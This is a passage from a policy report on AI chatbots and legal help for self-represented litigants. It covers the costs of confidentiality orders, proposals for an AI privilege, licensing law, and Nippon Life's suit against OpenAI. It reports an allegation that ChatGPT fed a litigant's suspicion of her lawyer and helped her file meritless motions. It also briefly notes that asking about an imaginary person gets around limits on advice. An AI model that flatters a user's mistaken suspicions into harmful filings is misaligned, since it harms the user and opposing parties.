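No court seems to have estimated the cost of these orders, so the estimate below rests on assumptions. A self-represented plaintiff receives 600 pages of confidential documents in a case that lasts a year. Her time is worth $20 an hour. Reading a page takes her two minutes, and AI cuts the total from 20 hours to four. A business account costs $30 a month per user, with a minimum of two users. Checking its terms and keeping the proof takes her four hours, or she can pay a lawyer $600 to do it.

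| How she handles the documents | Money | Her time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free chatbot, if no order applied | $0 | 4 hours | $80 |
| Reads everything herself | $0 | 20 hours | $400 |
| Business account, checks the terms herself | $720 | 8 hours | $880 |
| Business account, lawyer checks the terms | $1,320 | 4 hours | $1,400 |

The cheapest way for her to comply is to work without AI, which costs $400 instead of the $80 it would cost with the free chatbot. The order therefore costs her $320, plus the value of anything she misses. With 3,000 pages, reading without AI would take 100 hours and cost $2,000, so a business account would be cheaper, at $1,200. The free chatbot would have cost $400, so the order would cost her $800, about twice the federal filing fee. A law firm that paid ten times as much per user, or $3,600 a year, would spend $90 a case if each lawyer handled 40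 cases a year.

She could also run a freely available AI model on her own computer, so the documents never reach a provider. This would meet the purpose of the *Morgan* order, but the order's wording assumes a contract with a provider, so she should ask the judge first. She would need technical skill and a fairly powerful computer, and a model small enough to run on it would be weaker than the leading chatbots.

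Fewer people face these costs than face the risk that their own chats will become evidence. Eviction and debt cases seldom involve trade secrets or personnel files, so most tenants and debtors will probably never face such an order. These orders matter more in employment and civil rights cases, where the number of self-represented plaintiffs has grown most and the employer or agency holds most of the evidence. For those plaintiffs, a few hundred dollars for permission to use AI on that evidence is a much larger expected loss than the $20 in the earlier example.

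## Weighing proposals for an AI privilege

People who cannot afford a lawyer face what *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) calls a "double bind": an opponent may later read what they tell a chatbot, but if they hold back, they get worse advice. Civil courts already tend to protect chats that people write to prepare a lawsuit, so a new privilege would matter most for questions people ask before that stage and for criminal suspects.

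Suppose that in the week the heating failed, months before the eviction notice, the tenant in California had asked a chatbot about withholding rent. If she told it she was short of money that month, it could warn her to set the rent aside in case a judge later ordered her to pay it. But the landlord could use the same detail to argue that she stopped paying because she didn't have the money, a risk she wouldn't face if she had told a lawyer instead.

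Vyas argues that the reasons for attorney-client privilege also apply to conversations with chatbots. People ask a chatbot, as they would a lawyer, to find out what the law is, and the quality of the answer depends on the facts they give. Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients in Court* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that *Heppner* rewards people who do no research, because they leave no record.

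AI companies also want a privilege. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), argued that AI chats need the same protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to life. He said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, has also called for an "AI privilege", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*.

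OpenAI has a commercial interest in an AI privilege. People who trust a chatbot with their secrets will probably use it more, and stored chats can be evidence against the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes how OpenAI resisted an order to give newspapers 20 million chats, stripped of identifying details, that might show copyright infringement. The judge rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. If every user had held a privilege, the company would have had a much better reason to refuse.

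### Robbins's case against a privilege

The American University law professor Ira Robbins makes the opposite case in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff relied on in *Heppner*. He argues that established privileges share four features: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who hears the information, a protected purpose such as getting legal advice, and a public benefit large enough to justify the lost evidence.

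Robbins argues that AI chats have none of them. A chatbot user has at most a contract whose terms the company can change, and no licensing board can discipline a chatbot. People use the same tool for many purposes, so courts would have to work out afterwards which messages were requests for legal advice. Nobody has shown that people will confide in a chatbot only if their chats are privileged. Robbins also points out that a calculator can do an accountant's sums, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. Courts can order people to hand over even intimate diaries, and he sees no reason to protect the same words because someone typed them into a chatbot.

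His other main concern is that a privilege would hide evidence. One of his examples is *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for academic peer review. The university had denied tenure to a professor, who alleged discrimination, and it wanted to keep confidential the files that could show whether she was right. A privilege for everybody would often help an institution against an individual in this way.

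Robbins also warns that parties could "launder" sensitive material by passing it through a chatbot and then claiming privilege. Courts already refuse to let clients hide old records by sending them to a lawyer, and the same rule would cover old records given to a chatbot. Courts would find it harder to deal with new material, such as a chatbot's summary of what the old records prove.

### People with no professional to confide in

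Robbins accepts that some people turn to AI because they cannot get professional help, though he mainly discusses mental health. He argues that the problem is a lack of services, which a rule of evidence cannot fix. This is a poor answer for legal help in the near term, because free legal aid cannot currently serve everyone who is eligible, and most of the middle class does not qualify.

Robbins's four requirements also differ in how hard they are to meet. A legislature could put a duty of secrecy on AI companies, and Robbins himself wants statutes with audits and penalties for companies that break their privacy promises. Sorting legal questions from other messages is difficult, but courts already separate legal from business advice when a lawyer gives a client both.

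The human relationship is harder to replace because a lawyer who knowingly presents false testimony can lose their licence. If a chatbot helps a litigant polish a false story, no one risks losing a licence, and a privilege would make it harder for the opponent to obtain the chat that proves the lie. The usual exception for crime and fraud would help only if the opponent already had some reason to suspect the lie.

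One objection to an AI privilege is that it would hide evidence. In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, a 2026 reply to Robbins and other commentators, Roth and Wexler describe a standard defence of attorney-client privilege, which is that it hides little evidence because clients would not have made the damaging statements without it. That defence works less well for chatbots, since people already tell them damaging things without any privilege.

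Suppose 100 people have something damaging to tell a chatbot. Eighty do not know that a chat can become evidence, so they tell it everything, and 20 know and hold back. A privilege would let the 20 speak freely and get better advice, and courts would lose no evidence from them, because without the privilege they would not have made those admissions. The other 80 would get the same advice, but courts would lose their admissions. If the aim is only to encourage candour, this is a bad trade, though it improves as more people learn about the risk.

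The argument from equality is stronger. All 80 could have kept the same admissions confidential by making them to a lawyer, and whether someone can do that depends largely on money. Confiding in a knowledgeable friend carries no privilege either, but that conversation seldom leaves a transcript.

### Arizona's one-sentence bill

The single operative sentence of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) said that a "person's communication with an artificial intelligence is privileged" if the person would have had a privilege when asking a human professional for the advice. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the professionals whose conversations already have this protection: lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals. The bill could therefore have covered an early question like the tenant's, asked before any lawsuit was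 expected.

The bill's main sponsor was Alexander Kolodin, a Republican legislator and practising lawyer. He argued that people get the best advice only if they can lay out all the facts, including things they did wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*). The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the House by 53 votes to 4 in February 2026. The Senate's judiciary committee held it in March without a vote, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

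The bill left almost every detail to the courts, as Kolodin intended. It did not define AI, list exceptions or state whether the provider could still train on the chats. It was also unclear whether a free chatbot would qualify. One judge could read the sentence as treating the chatbot as if it were a lawyer, which would make the conversation confidential. Another might follow Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies and refuse the privilege.

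Companies would also have gained from the Arizona bill. The word "person" in a statute usually includes a company, and a company's conversations with its lawyers are already privileged, so its employees could have claimed the same privilege for legal questions they put to a chatbot. Under the federal rules of evidence, a state privilege generally does not apply in federal prosecutions or to claims under federal law. The bill could therefore have helped tenants and debtors in state courts, but it would have done little for the federal civil rights plaintiffs who make up most of the recent growth in self-represented cases.

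### Narrower designs

Roth and Wexler think courts can protect many chatbot conversations without a new privilege. They argue that *Kovel*, the ruling on a law firm's accountant, also covers helpers the client chooses, if the client needs them to get a lawyer's help. They would apply the same test to a client who uses a chatbot to organize facts for a meeting, or to do research that an overworked public defender has no time for.

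This design could favour poor clients over rich ones, because it is harder to show that a chatbot was necessary when the client's lawyer has plenty of time. A tenant preparing for an appointment at a legal aid office might qualify even if the office then turned her away, since the privilege extends to people seeking to become clients. But the design would not help someone with no prospect of a lawyer.

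Vyas considers work product the easier solution, and would extend the stronger protection for the opinions of lawyers and other representatives to the opinions of "a party". Vyas would also add a sentence counting an AI system as a representative, so that the chatbot's answers had the same protection as the user's questions. Because "a party" includes a company, the change would also make the opinions of a company's managers about a lawsuit almost impossible to obtain. Gundlach and Smith proposed adding only "an unrepresented party", which leaves companies out because they generally cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer.

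An amendment could also settle whether work product protection covers material that a party prepares itself. Roth and Wexler point to a 1981 decision by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi that denied protection to material a client had prepared, despite the text of the rule.

Rewording the rule does not help a litigant who does not know that she can object. Vyas suggests presuming that the protection applies, so that the opponent has to argue against it. Vyas also proposes that each party fill in a form at the start of a case, sorting its AI use into red for legal opinions, green for plain facts and yellow for mixtures. This could do more harm, because a self-represented litigant would have to make the legal distinctions herself and tell her opponent how she had used AI.

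A third design would protect only approved legal tools. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the law professor Peter Swire suggests considering a privilege for chatbots that clearly announce they are acting as a lawyer or doctor. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, could imagine protection for vetted tools supervised by licensed professionals. If legal aid groups offered such tools free, their clients would gain the most. If only expensive products won approval, the benefit would go to people who could already pay. Many people would also ask an ordinary chatbot first, without knowing that the choice of tool mattered. A chatbot that announced it was acting as a lawyer might also break licensing laws.

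Legislatures could instead limit what AI companies keep and disclose, as Robbins prefers. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally require companies to delete them after two years. The bill was still in committee in November 2026, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a technical version, in which the company processes chats in a sealed environment where its own staff cannot read them, so it generally cannot hand them over.

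These limits would give users of free chatbots some of the terms that enterprise customers already get by contract, so people without money should gain the most. Better terms could also help them in court. According to a report by the New York City Bar Association, the protection of AI chats depends on context, including how a tool's privacy policy affects the user's expectation of confidentiality. But limits on the company don't protect the copy in the user's own account, which an opponent can request in discovery. They would not have helped Heppner either, because agents found his documents in his home.

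### An employment case in both directions

In this hypothetical example, a 58-year-old warehouse worker thinks her manager gives the best shifts to younger staff. In March she asks a free chatbot whether this is legal, and admits that she once added hours to her timesheet. In April she complains to the company, and her manager asks the company's AI tool how to get rid of her without it looking like revenge. The company fires her in May, and she sues without a lawyer.

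The manager's chat would raise her chance of winning a year's lost pay, or $36,000, from 25 to 70 percent. Her own chat could reduce that sum. Under *McKennon v. Nashville Banner*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision, an employer that discovers misconduct for which it would have fired the worker generally owes lost pay only up to the date of discovery. If the company reads her admission four months after firing her, she can win only $12,000.

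| Chats that become evidence | Her chance of winning | Award if she wins | Average value of her claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 70% | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| Neither | 25% | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Only the manager's | 70% | $36,000 | $25,200 |
| Only hers | 25% | $12,000 | $3,000 |

A broad privilege would keep both chats out and leave her only $600 better off than if both came in. Work product protection would probably cover neither chat, because she wrote to the chatbot before any dispute and the manager was making a staffing decision. If she had made the same admission in June, while preparing her lawsuit, the protection would probably have covered only her chat, and her claim would be worth $25,200. Approved-tool protection would have the same effect if she had used an approved tool and the manager had not. New Jersey's two-year limit would change nothing, since she would have to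 file a federal discrimination complaint within 300 days at most.

She does worst when only her own chat becomes evidence. That can already happen if the manager asks the company's lawyer instead of a chatbot. The crime-fraud exception might not apply, because unlawful retaliation by an employer is not necessarily a crime or fraud.

A legislature could avoid this by giving a privilege only to individuals who seek advice about their own affairs. The worker would keep her chat private and still obtain the manager's. But wealthy individuals would also qualify, including Heppner and any landlord who owns his buildings in his own name.

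The table probably understates how much a broad privilege would harm her. Under every design, the company's lawyer can ask her under oath about her timesheets, and the company can check its own records. She can question the manager about his motives, but he is unlikely to admit to revenge, and his chat may be the only written proof of it.

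## Tracing how licensing rules limit AI legal advice

Licensing laws have not stopped general chatbots from answering legal questions. These chatbots tell people what to do about their own cases and draft the court papers, although all fifty states ban unauthorized practice and some definitions of legal practice seem to cover these activities. The laws probably do more to hold back specialized tools and trained volunteers, but a lawsuit pending in Chicago could extend them to general chatbots. If the laws did keep chatbots from answering legal questions, people without lawyers would lose most of AI's benefit, regardless of the confidentiality rules.

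### The line between information and advice

The Illinois Supreme Court has defined the practice of law to include preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes this definition in its complaint against OpenAI. Taken literally, such definitions might cover a newspaper's legal column, so courts distinguish legal advice from legal information, which anyone may give. For Pathak, information becomes advice when someone applies the law to a particular person's facts and that person can be expected to rely on the conclusion. The reader of a legal handbook still has to decide how the law applies to her, which a client would leave to the adviser.

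Suppose a debt collector sues a woman in autumn 2026 for $4,000 in old credit card debt. She tells a chatbot that she made her last payment in May 2021 and asks what she can do. Her state gives collectors three years to sue. The chatbot could answer in four ways.

| The chatbot's answer | How a court would probably treat it |
| --- | --- |
| Collectors have a limited time to sue, and a defendant can defeat a late lawsuit by raising this defence. | Information |
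| The court has a standard answer form. Here is what each box means and where to file it. | Usually information, but choosing the form for her may be advice |
| Your last payment was more than five years ago, so the lawsuit is probably too late. Tick the box for that defence. | Advice |
| Here is your completed answer, with a motion asking the court to dismiss the case. Sign both and file them by Friday. | Advice and preparation of court papers |

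The general statement of law helps her only if she realizes that the date of her last payment matters. Pathak describes a South Carolina father, Turner, who had fallen behind on child support and had no lawyer at his hearing. He told the judge that he had broken his back and struggled with addiction. Inability to pay was a complete defence, but the judge sentenced him to twelve months in jail. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2011. Pathak uses the case to argue that people without lawyers need legal knowledge, which a chatbot may lawfully supply. But Turner had already stated the right facts. He needed somebody to connect them to the law, which the ban prevents a chatbot from doing.

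Pathak proposes keeping chatbots within the law by having them offer a menu of legal categories and past cases, refuse uploaded documents and limit how much users can type. People would have to decide for themselves which cases resembled their own. This would prevent some bad advice but also remove the follow-up questions that help people who leave out important facts. The line is also easy to get around, since the woman could ask about an imaginary person who last paid in May 2021 and receive the same conclusion as a general example.

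### From printed forms to DoNotPay

Courts drew the distinction for books and typists long before they applied it to software. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling a book with hundreds of pages of legal forms, despite a county lawyers' association's attempt to stop him. In 1978 Florida's Supreme Court let Marilyn Brumbaugh sell printed divorce forms but forbade her to ask customers about their marriages and then choose the forms for them.

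Software that asks questions and fills in forms resembles Brumbaugh's service more than Dacey's book. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that it was unauthorized practice of law for a bankruptcy website to determine where to put users' information, which property to claim as exempt from creditors and which laws to cite.

Texas lawmakers were more permissive. In 1999 a federal judge there banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare their own legal documents. Within months the legislature exempted software that conspicuously warns users it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. A chatbot with such a warning might qualify for the exemption, although its drafters were not thinking of chatbots.

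LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, faced similar claims in several states. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri allowed a suit by its customers to continue because he saw little difference between its questionnaire and a lawyer's interview. LegalZoom settled that suit. It also fought North Carolina's state bar for years before reaching an agreement in 2015. The next year the state's legislature permitted such websites on conditions, including that a licensed lawyer review the blank forms. The company grew despite these disputes, but a small nonprofit could hardly have paid for them.

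DoNotPay, which began by helping people contest parking tickets, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. He dropped the plan and said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, acted against DoNotPay in September 2024. It accused the company of promising a substitute for a human lawyer without testing whether its service performed like one. DoNotPay settled, paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The case did not depend on licensing law. The order bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence, but does not stop it from offering legal help.

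### Free advice from trained volunteers

Upsolve, a nonprofit best known for free software that helps people file for bankruptcy, wanted to train nonlawyers, such as clergy, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. The volunteers would follow a written guide to help defendants decide whether to respond and which boxes to tick on the state's one-page answer form. They would refer harder cases to lawyers.

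Because this advice could be a crime in New York, Upsolve and a Bronx pastor, John Udo-Okon, sued the state's attorney general in 2022 before starting the programme. They argued that the First Amendment protects such advice as speech. A federal trial judge found that they would probably win and barred the state from enforcing the law against them while the case continued.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court cancelled that protection in *Upsolve v. James*. It accepted that the law restricted the volunteers' speech, but held that the restriction was content-neutral in the legal sense. The law therefore had to pass only an intermediate constitutional test, not the strictest one. Under the intermediate test, a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to apply that test. It did not decide whether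 New York may ban the programme, but it left the volunteers exposed to prosecution in the meantime.

Pathak reads the ruling as confirming that, in New York, helping people fill in a form designed for those representing themselves is the practice of law. A trained Upsolve volunteer would give the third answer in the table above, for free, about a one-page form. If an AI company used a free-speech argument to defend a chatbot that gave the same answer, it would face this precedent in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the appeals court covers.

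### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators have also tried to regulate chatbots directly. As introduced in March 2025, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) would have made a company liable if its chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if it came from a person without a licence in medicine or certain other professions. Later versions added the practice of law. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, users could have sued for their losses, and for their lawyers' fees if the violation was wilful. The article criticises the sponsors for presenting the bill as a ban on impersonating professionals, because a chatbot could break it without claiming to have a licence.

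The sponsors of a New York chatbot bill wanted professional advice to come only from licensed humans, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Their memo quoted a newspaper report about warnings from the American Psychological Association, so the best-known example of harm behind the bill came from mental health rather than law. A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop reports.

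In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of the state's lawyers backed the bill but worried that its breadth could discourage legitimate uses of AI, since it covered interior designers and land surveyors as well as lawyers and doctors. The committee suggested starting with the professions in which mistakes most directly threaten people's health, safety or constitutional rights.

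Legislators narrowed the bill considerably in May 2026. New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 6545-C* (2025) contains the last version:

- An operator may not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would break the licensing laws if a human did it.
- A notice that the user is talking to a machine does not protect the operator.
- The operator is not liable if the user deliberately got around its safeguards.
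- The attorney general, not the user, may go to court, and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

A chatbot would clearly violate this version if it introduced itself as "Attorney Garcia" and drafted the debtor's answer. If it drafted the same answer without pretending to be anyone, it probably would not, although a court might decide that acting like a lawyer amounts to impersonating one. The amendment also took away the right to compensation, so a tenant who lost her home because of a fake lawyer's advice would depend on the attorney general choosing to act.

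The bill did not pass in the 2026 session. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June and lists no later action. Roy's *Legislature concludes for '26* (2026) reported the same day that legislators had finished their work for the year.

Other states have mostly left legal advice alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year, about half of them on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Some bills restrict professional services, but mainly in mental health. Virginia and Tennessee considered bills to stop AI from diagnosing or treating people or posing as a licensed professional, and Illinois and Nevada had already restricted AI therapy in 2025. Among bills that had passed at least one chamber by mid-March, the restrictions on professional advice marked in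 Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) concerned health, not law. The law firm Dechert also thought New York's original text could expose some companies to more liability than other states' laws, because it covered so many professions and let users sue.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The main test of the existing laws began as an ordinary insurance dispute. Graciela Dela Torre stopped receiving disability benefits in 2021 and sued the insurer, Nippon Life, in 2022. In a January 2024 settlement, she accepted a payment, gave up all further claims and agreed to end the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that the settlement was final.

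According to Nippon Life, Dela Torre gave the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. Its answer supported her suspicion. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, in that case, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. When the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a new one. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports that Nippon Life claims $300,000 in costs.

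Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It accuses the company of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order permanently barring ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. The order would affect people without lawyers far more than the damages would.

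OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026), and that users are responsible for misuse (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish analysed both sides' arguments in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

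Kalish thinks the licensing claim would be easy to accept if a friend had written Dela Torre's papers, because people may represent themselves but an unlicensed friend may not do their legal work. The claim would be just as easy to reject if she had copied the arguments from a handbook. A chatbot writes for one person, as the friend would, but like the handbook it is a product that the litigant uses herself.

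OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice, but also as software that predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract. These descriptions need not contradict each other, although Kalish thinks they do, because a tool can be useful without intending anything. Nippon Life's better reply is that the court should examine what OpenAI knew and intended when it designed and monitored ChatGPT, rather than whether the software had intentions. But to prove interference, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement, which is hard when a company handles an enormous number of conversations automatically.

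Nippon Life's choice of statute may also limit what the case decides. Illinois has an old law that bars unlicensed individuals from providing legal services and a 1917 law that bars corporations from doing so. Kalish notes that the corporate law looks like the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon Life relied only on the law for individuals. If Nippon Life loses, another plaintiff could still sue under the corporate law.

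Liability could reduce AI legal help for people with little money even if no court banned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider earns $240 a year from a subscriber and $5 from a free user, and that one in every 10,000 people who ask legal questions brings about a claim that costs the provider $300,000. The average cost is $30 per person, which is less than the provider earns from a subscriber but more than it earns from a free user, so it would have good reason to refuse free users first. At one claim per 100,000 people, the average cost would be $3, less than it earns from either group.

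### Whether chatbots refuse

Providers' terms appear to restrict legal advice more than their chatbots do. According to Nippon Life's complaint, OpenAI changed its rules on 29 October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. AI Law Wiki quotes an exception for advice with "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions, but Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

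The terms may not restrict someone who asks about her own case, because she is not advising anyone. They apply more naturally to a church volunteer who uses ChatGPT to advise a member of the congregation. They could therefore discourage people who might help a confused or frightened litigant use the tool well.

General-purpose chatbots do give tailored legal advice. Nippon Life's complaint reproduces examples in which ChatGPT drafts a court paper, researches the law, analyses a problem and advises the user. ChatGPT also identified possible errors by the judge in Lynn White's eviction case and drafted her appeal papers. Claude told prosecutors that it could not formally give legal advice, but it had already helped Bradley Heppner work out his defence. In the tests Markovich described, general-purpose models answered litigants' questions about next steps and hearings. The faults she listed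 included misunderstandings but not refusals.

People are getting answers they consider useful. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more clients now ask AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer. This evidence doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse or give vaguer answers than they could, but the rapid growth of AI-written complaints would be hard to explain if refusals were common. Licensing laws have so far done little to limit the help people get from general chatbots with their own cases.

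### Specialized tools, legal aid and courts

A company takes on more legal risk by offering a specialized legal tool than by offering a general chatbot that gives the same answer. The Illinois law that Nippon Life relies on also covers anyone "holding himself or herself out to provide legal services", and a company that advertises help with eviction cases is much closer to doing that than one that sells a general assistant. Yet the specialized tool may be safer for users, because its makers can check local deadlines and test it on typical eviction notices. Licensing laws may therefore lead people to use an untested tool instead of a carefully tested one.

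Browder's abandoned courtroom experiment is direct evidence that the threat of prosecution can stop a product, although the loss of this one may not have mattered to many defendants. Useful tools that nobody built are much harder to count. Licensing is probably one obstacle among several, since investors may also avoid this market because the customers have little money, and reliable tools are hard to build, as the Stanford students found.

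Legal aid groups and courts could be more cautious than large AI companies because they have less money for a legal fight. The original Senate version of New York's bill, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), covered any organization or government entity that deployed a chatbot, which would have included a court's self-help assistant. The last version does not mention government entities. But it exempts developers that license their technology to someone else, so a tenants' association, rather than OpenAI, would have been responsible for a chatbot it offered using OpenAI's model. Penalties of $15,000 a day could reach $300,000 in 20 days.

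Upsolve is the clearest case of a nonprofit holding back because of licensing laws: it went to court before its volunteers advised anyone. Chien and Kim favour legal aid tools that clients use directly, but these could face the same risk of breaking those laws.

Courts are building AI tools that avoid giving legal advice. Pathak describes one at Orange County Superior Court in California that translates court materials into Spanish and Vietnamese. The Los Angeles tools also do not tell defendants what to argue. Licensing laws are only part of the reason, because courts also have to stay neutral.

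### Lawyers' tools

The licensing laws do not stop a lawyer from using AI to produce the fourth answer in the table, as long as the lawyer takes responsibility for it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association approved on 31 October, are based on the assumption that lawyers will keep using AI, and cover matters such as checking its work, telling clients about its use and charging for it.

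AI companies are investing in products for licensed lawyers, to whom they can sell drafting tools without fearing a licensing suit. Microsoft released Copilot for Legal in October 2026, with more than 20 skills for tasks such as reviewing and drafting contracts. Microsoft was the fourth of the largest AI companies in five months to build a set of legal products, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026).

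If states required a lawyer to review AI legal advice, a fifteen-minute review at $300 an hour would cost $75. A company would hardly notice the cost, but a debtor would be paying for something that had been free. She would also have to find a lawyer willing to take such a small job and accept responsibility for the result.

### The case for licensing

If Nippon Life's account is right, Dela Torre's story is a good argument for licensing. Her lawyer told her something true that she did not want to hear, a chatbot encouraged her to ignore it, and she lost her lawyers. Unlike the chatbot, which had no licence, a lawyer who filed dozens of hopeless motions would risk fines and possibly lose their licence.

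A New York City Bar Association committee concluded in August 2026 that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. That claim is too sweeping for a simple debt case in which the only question is whether the collector sued in time. It is more convincing for decisions such as whether to accept a settlement, where a good adviser considers both the law and how the client will live with the result.

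Other people bear some of the cost of bad advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* argues that AI makes businesses more likely to have to defend against frivolous or defective lawsuits. Nippon Life can afford $300,000, but a much smaller bill might ruin a small landlord or a former spouse. Judges can already punish or restrict people who file abusive papers, though usually only after the opponent has spent the money.

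Mistakes also do more damage to people with no savings. Suppose the collector in the earlier example offers to settle the $4,000 debt for $1,500, and a chatbot advises the woman to refuse because the lawsuit came too late. If the chatbot is right, she pays nothing and saves $1,500. If it is wrong, she owes the full $4,000, $2,500 more than the offer.

| The woman's situation | Gain if the chatbot is right | Loss if it is wrong | How often it must be right for her to benefit on average |
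| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has an offer and some savings | $1,500 | $2,500 | 63% |
| Has an offer but no savings, so losing also costs her $3,000 in missed rent and fees | $1,500 | $5,500 | 79% |
| Would otherwise ignore the lawsuit and owe $4,000 | $4,000 | $0, apart from her time | Almost any success rate |

The same chatbot could be dangerous for someone who has a settlement offer and no savings, but valuable for someone who would otherwise do nothing. In Los Angeles, 94 percent of debt defendants do not respond to the lawsuit. A ban on chatbot legal advice protects people who would give up a good settlement or dismiss a competent lawyer, but it also denies help to many people who have neither. Requiring chatbots to ask about existing offers and lawyers before giving advice would protect the first group and still let the second get help.

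### Who complains

Licensing laws were meant to protect clients from early on. In an 1841 case that Kalish cites, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the law protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness" of people who only pretended to be lawyers. But some other states let almost anyone practise, including every citizen over 21 in New Hampshire from 1842 and every voter in Indiana from 1851. In the late 1800s, as lawyers did more of their work outside court, they began to compete with corporations, and the 1917 Illinois law followed. Since then, it has been hard to separate protecting clients from protecting lawyers' income.

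A survey of state enforcement around 1980 suggests that enforcement did not depend much on proof that anyone had suffered harm. Deborah Rhode, the Stanford law professor who conducted it, found that only about 2 percent of the inquiries, investigations and complaints she counted came from customers and involved a specific injury. If the laws mainly protected clients, unhappy clients should have brought most of the complaints. But the evidence is old, and people who receive bad advice may never realize it was bad or know where to complain.

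The software cases differ in who brought them and whether anyone was harmed. LegalZoom's customers sued it in Missouri, and *Reynoso* involved a real bankruptcy that the website had handled badly. A lawyers' association pursued Dacey, and North Carolina's bar pursued LegalZoom. MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay in 2023, but a judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. Nippon Life is the opponent of the person who received the advice. An order against ChatGPT would protect the insurer from more lawsuits, but it would also help other insurers, landlords and debt collectors whose opponents have no lawyer.

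### Whether the rules keep prices high

A licensing law can raise prices by limiting how many people may do the work. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers in licensed occupations earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without licences. Their estimate covers many occupations, and some of the difference may reflect skill they could not measure. If the 18 percent premium applied to the whole $1,800 fee in the earlier debt example, the fee without licensing would be about $1,525. That is still more than the average monthly income of tenants who applied for help in Memphis.

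Cheaper lawyers would therefore not help the poorest defendants much. These defendants would gain more from helpers who are not lawyers and have not spent three years and a large sum on law school. Two hours with a trained helper paid $30 an hour would cost $60, and Upsolve's volunteers would have charged nothing.

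## Comparing places with looser licensing rules

If licensing laws block much of the help AI could give people without lawyers, those people should do better where the laws are looser. Cheap new services should appear there and reach tenants and debtors. Fewer tenants and debtors there should then lose by default than in similar places with strict laws, and harm from bad advice should not cancel the gain.

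Three places have loosened their rules enough to be worth checking, but they loosened different rules.

| Place | Who may own a law firm | Who may give legal advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
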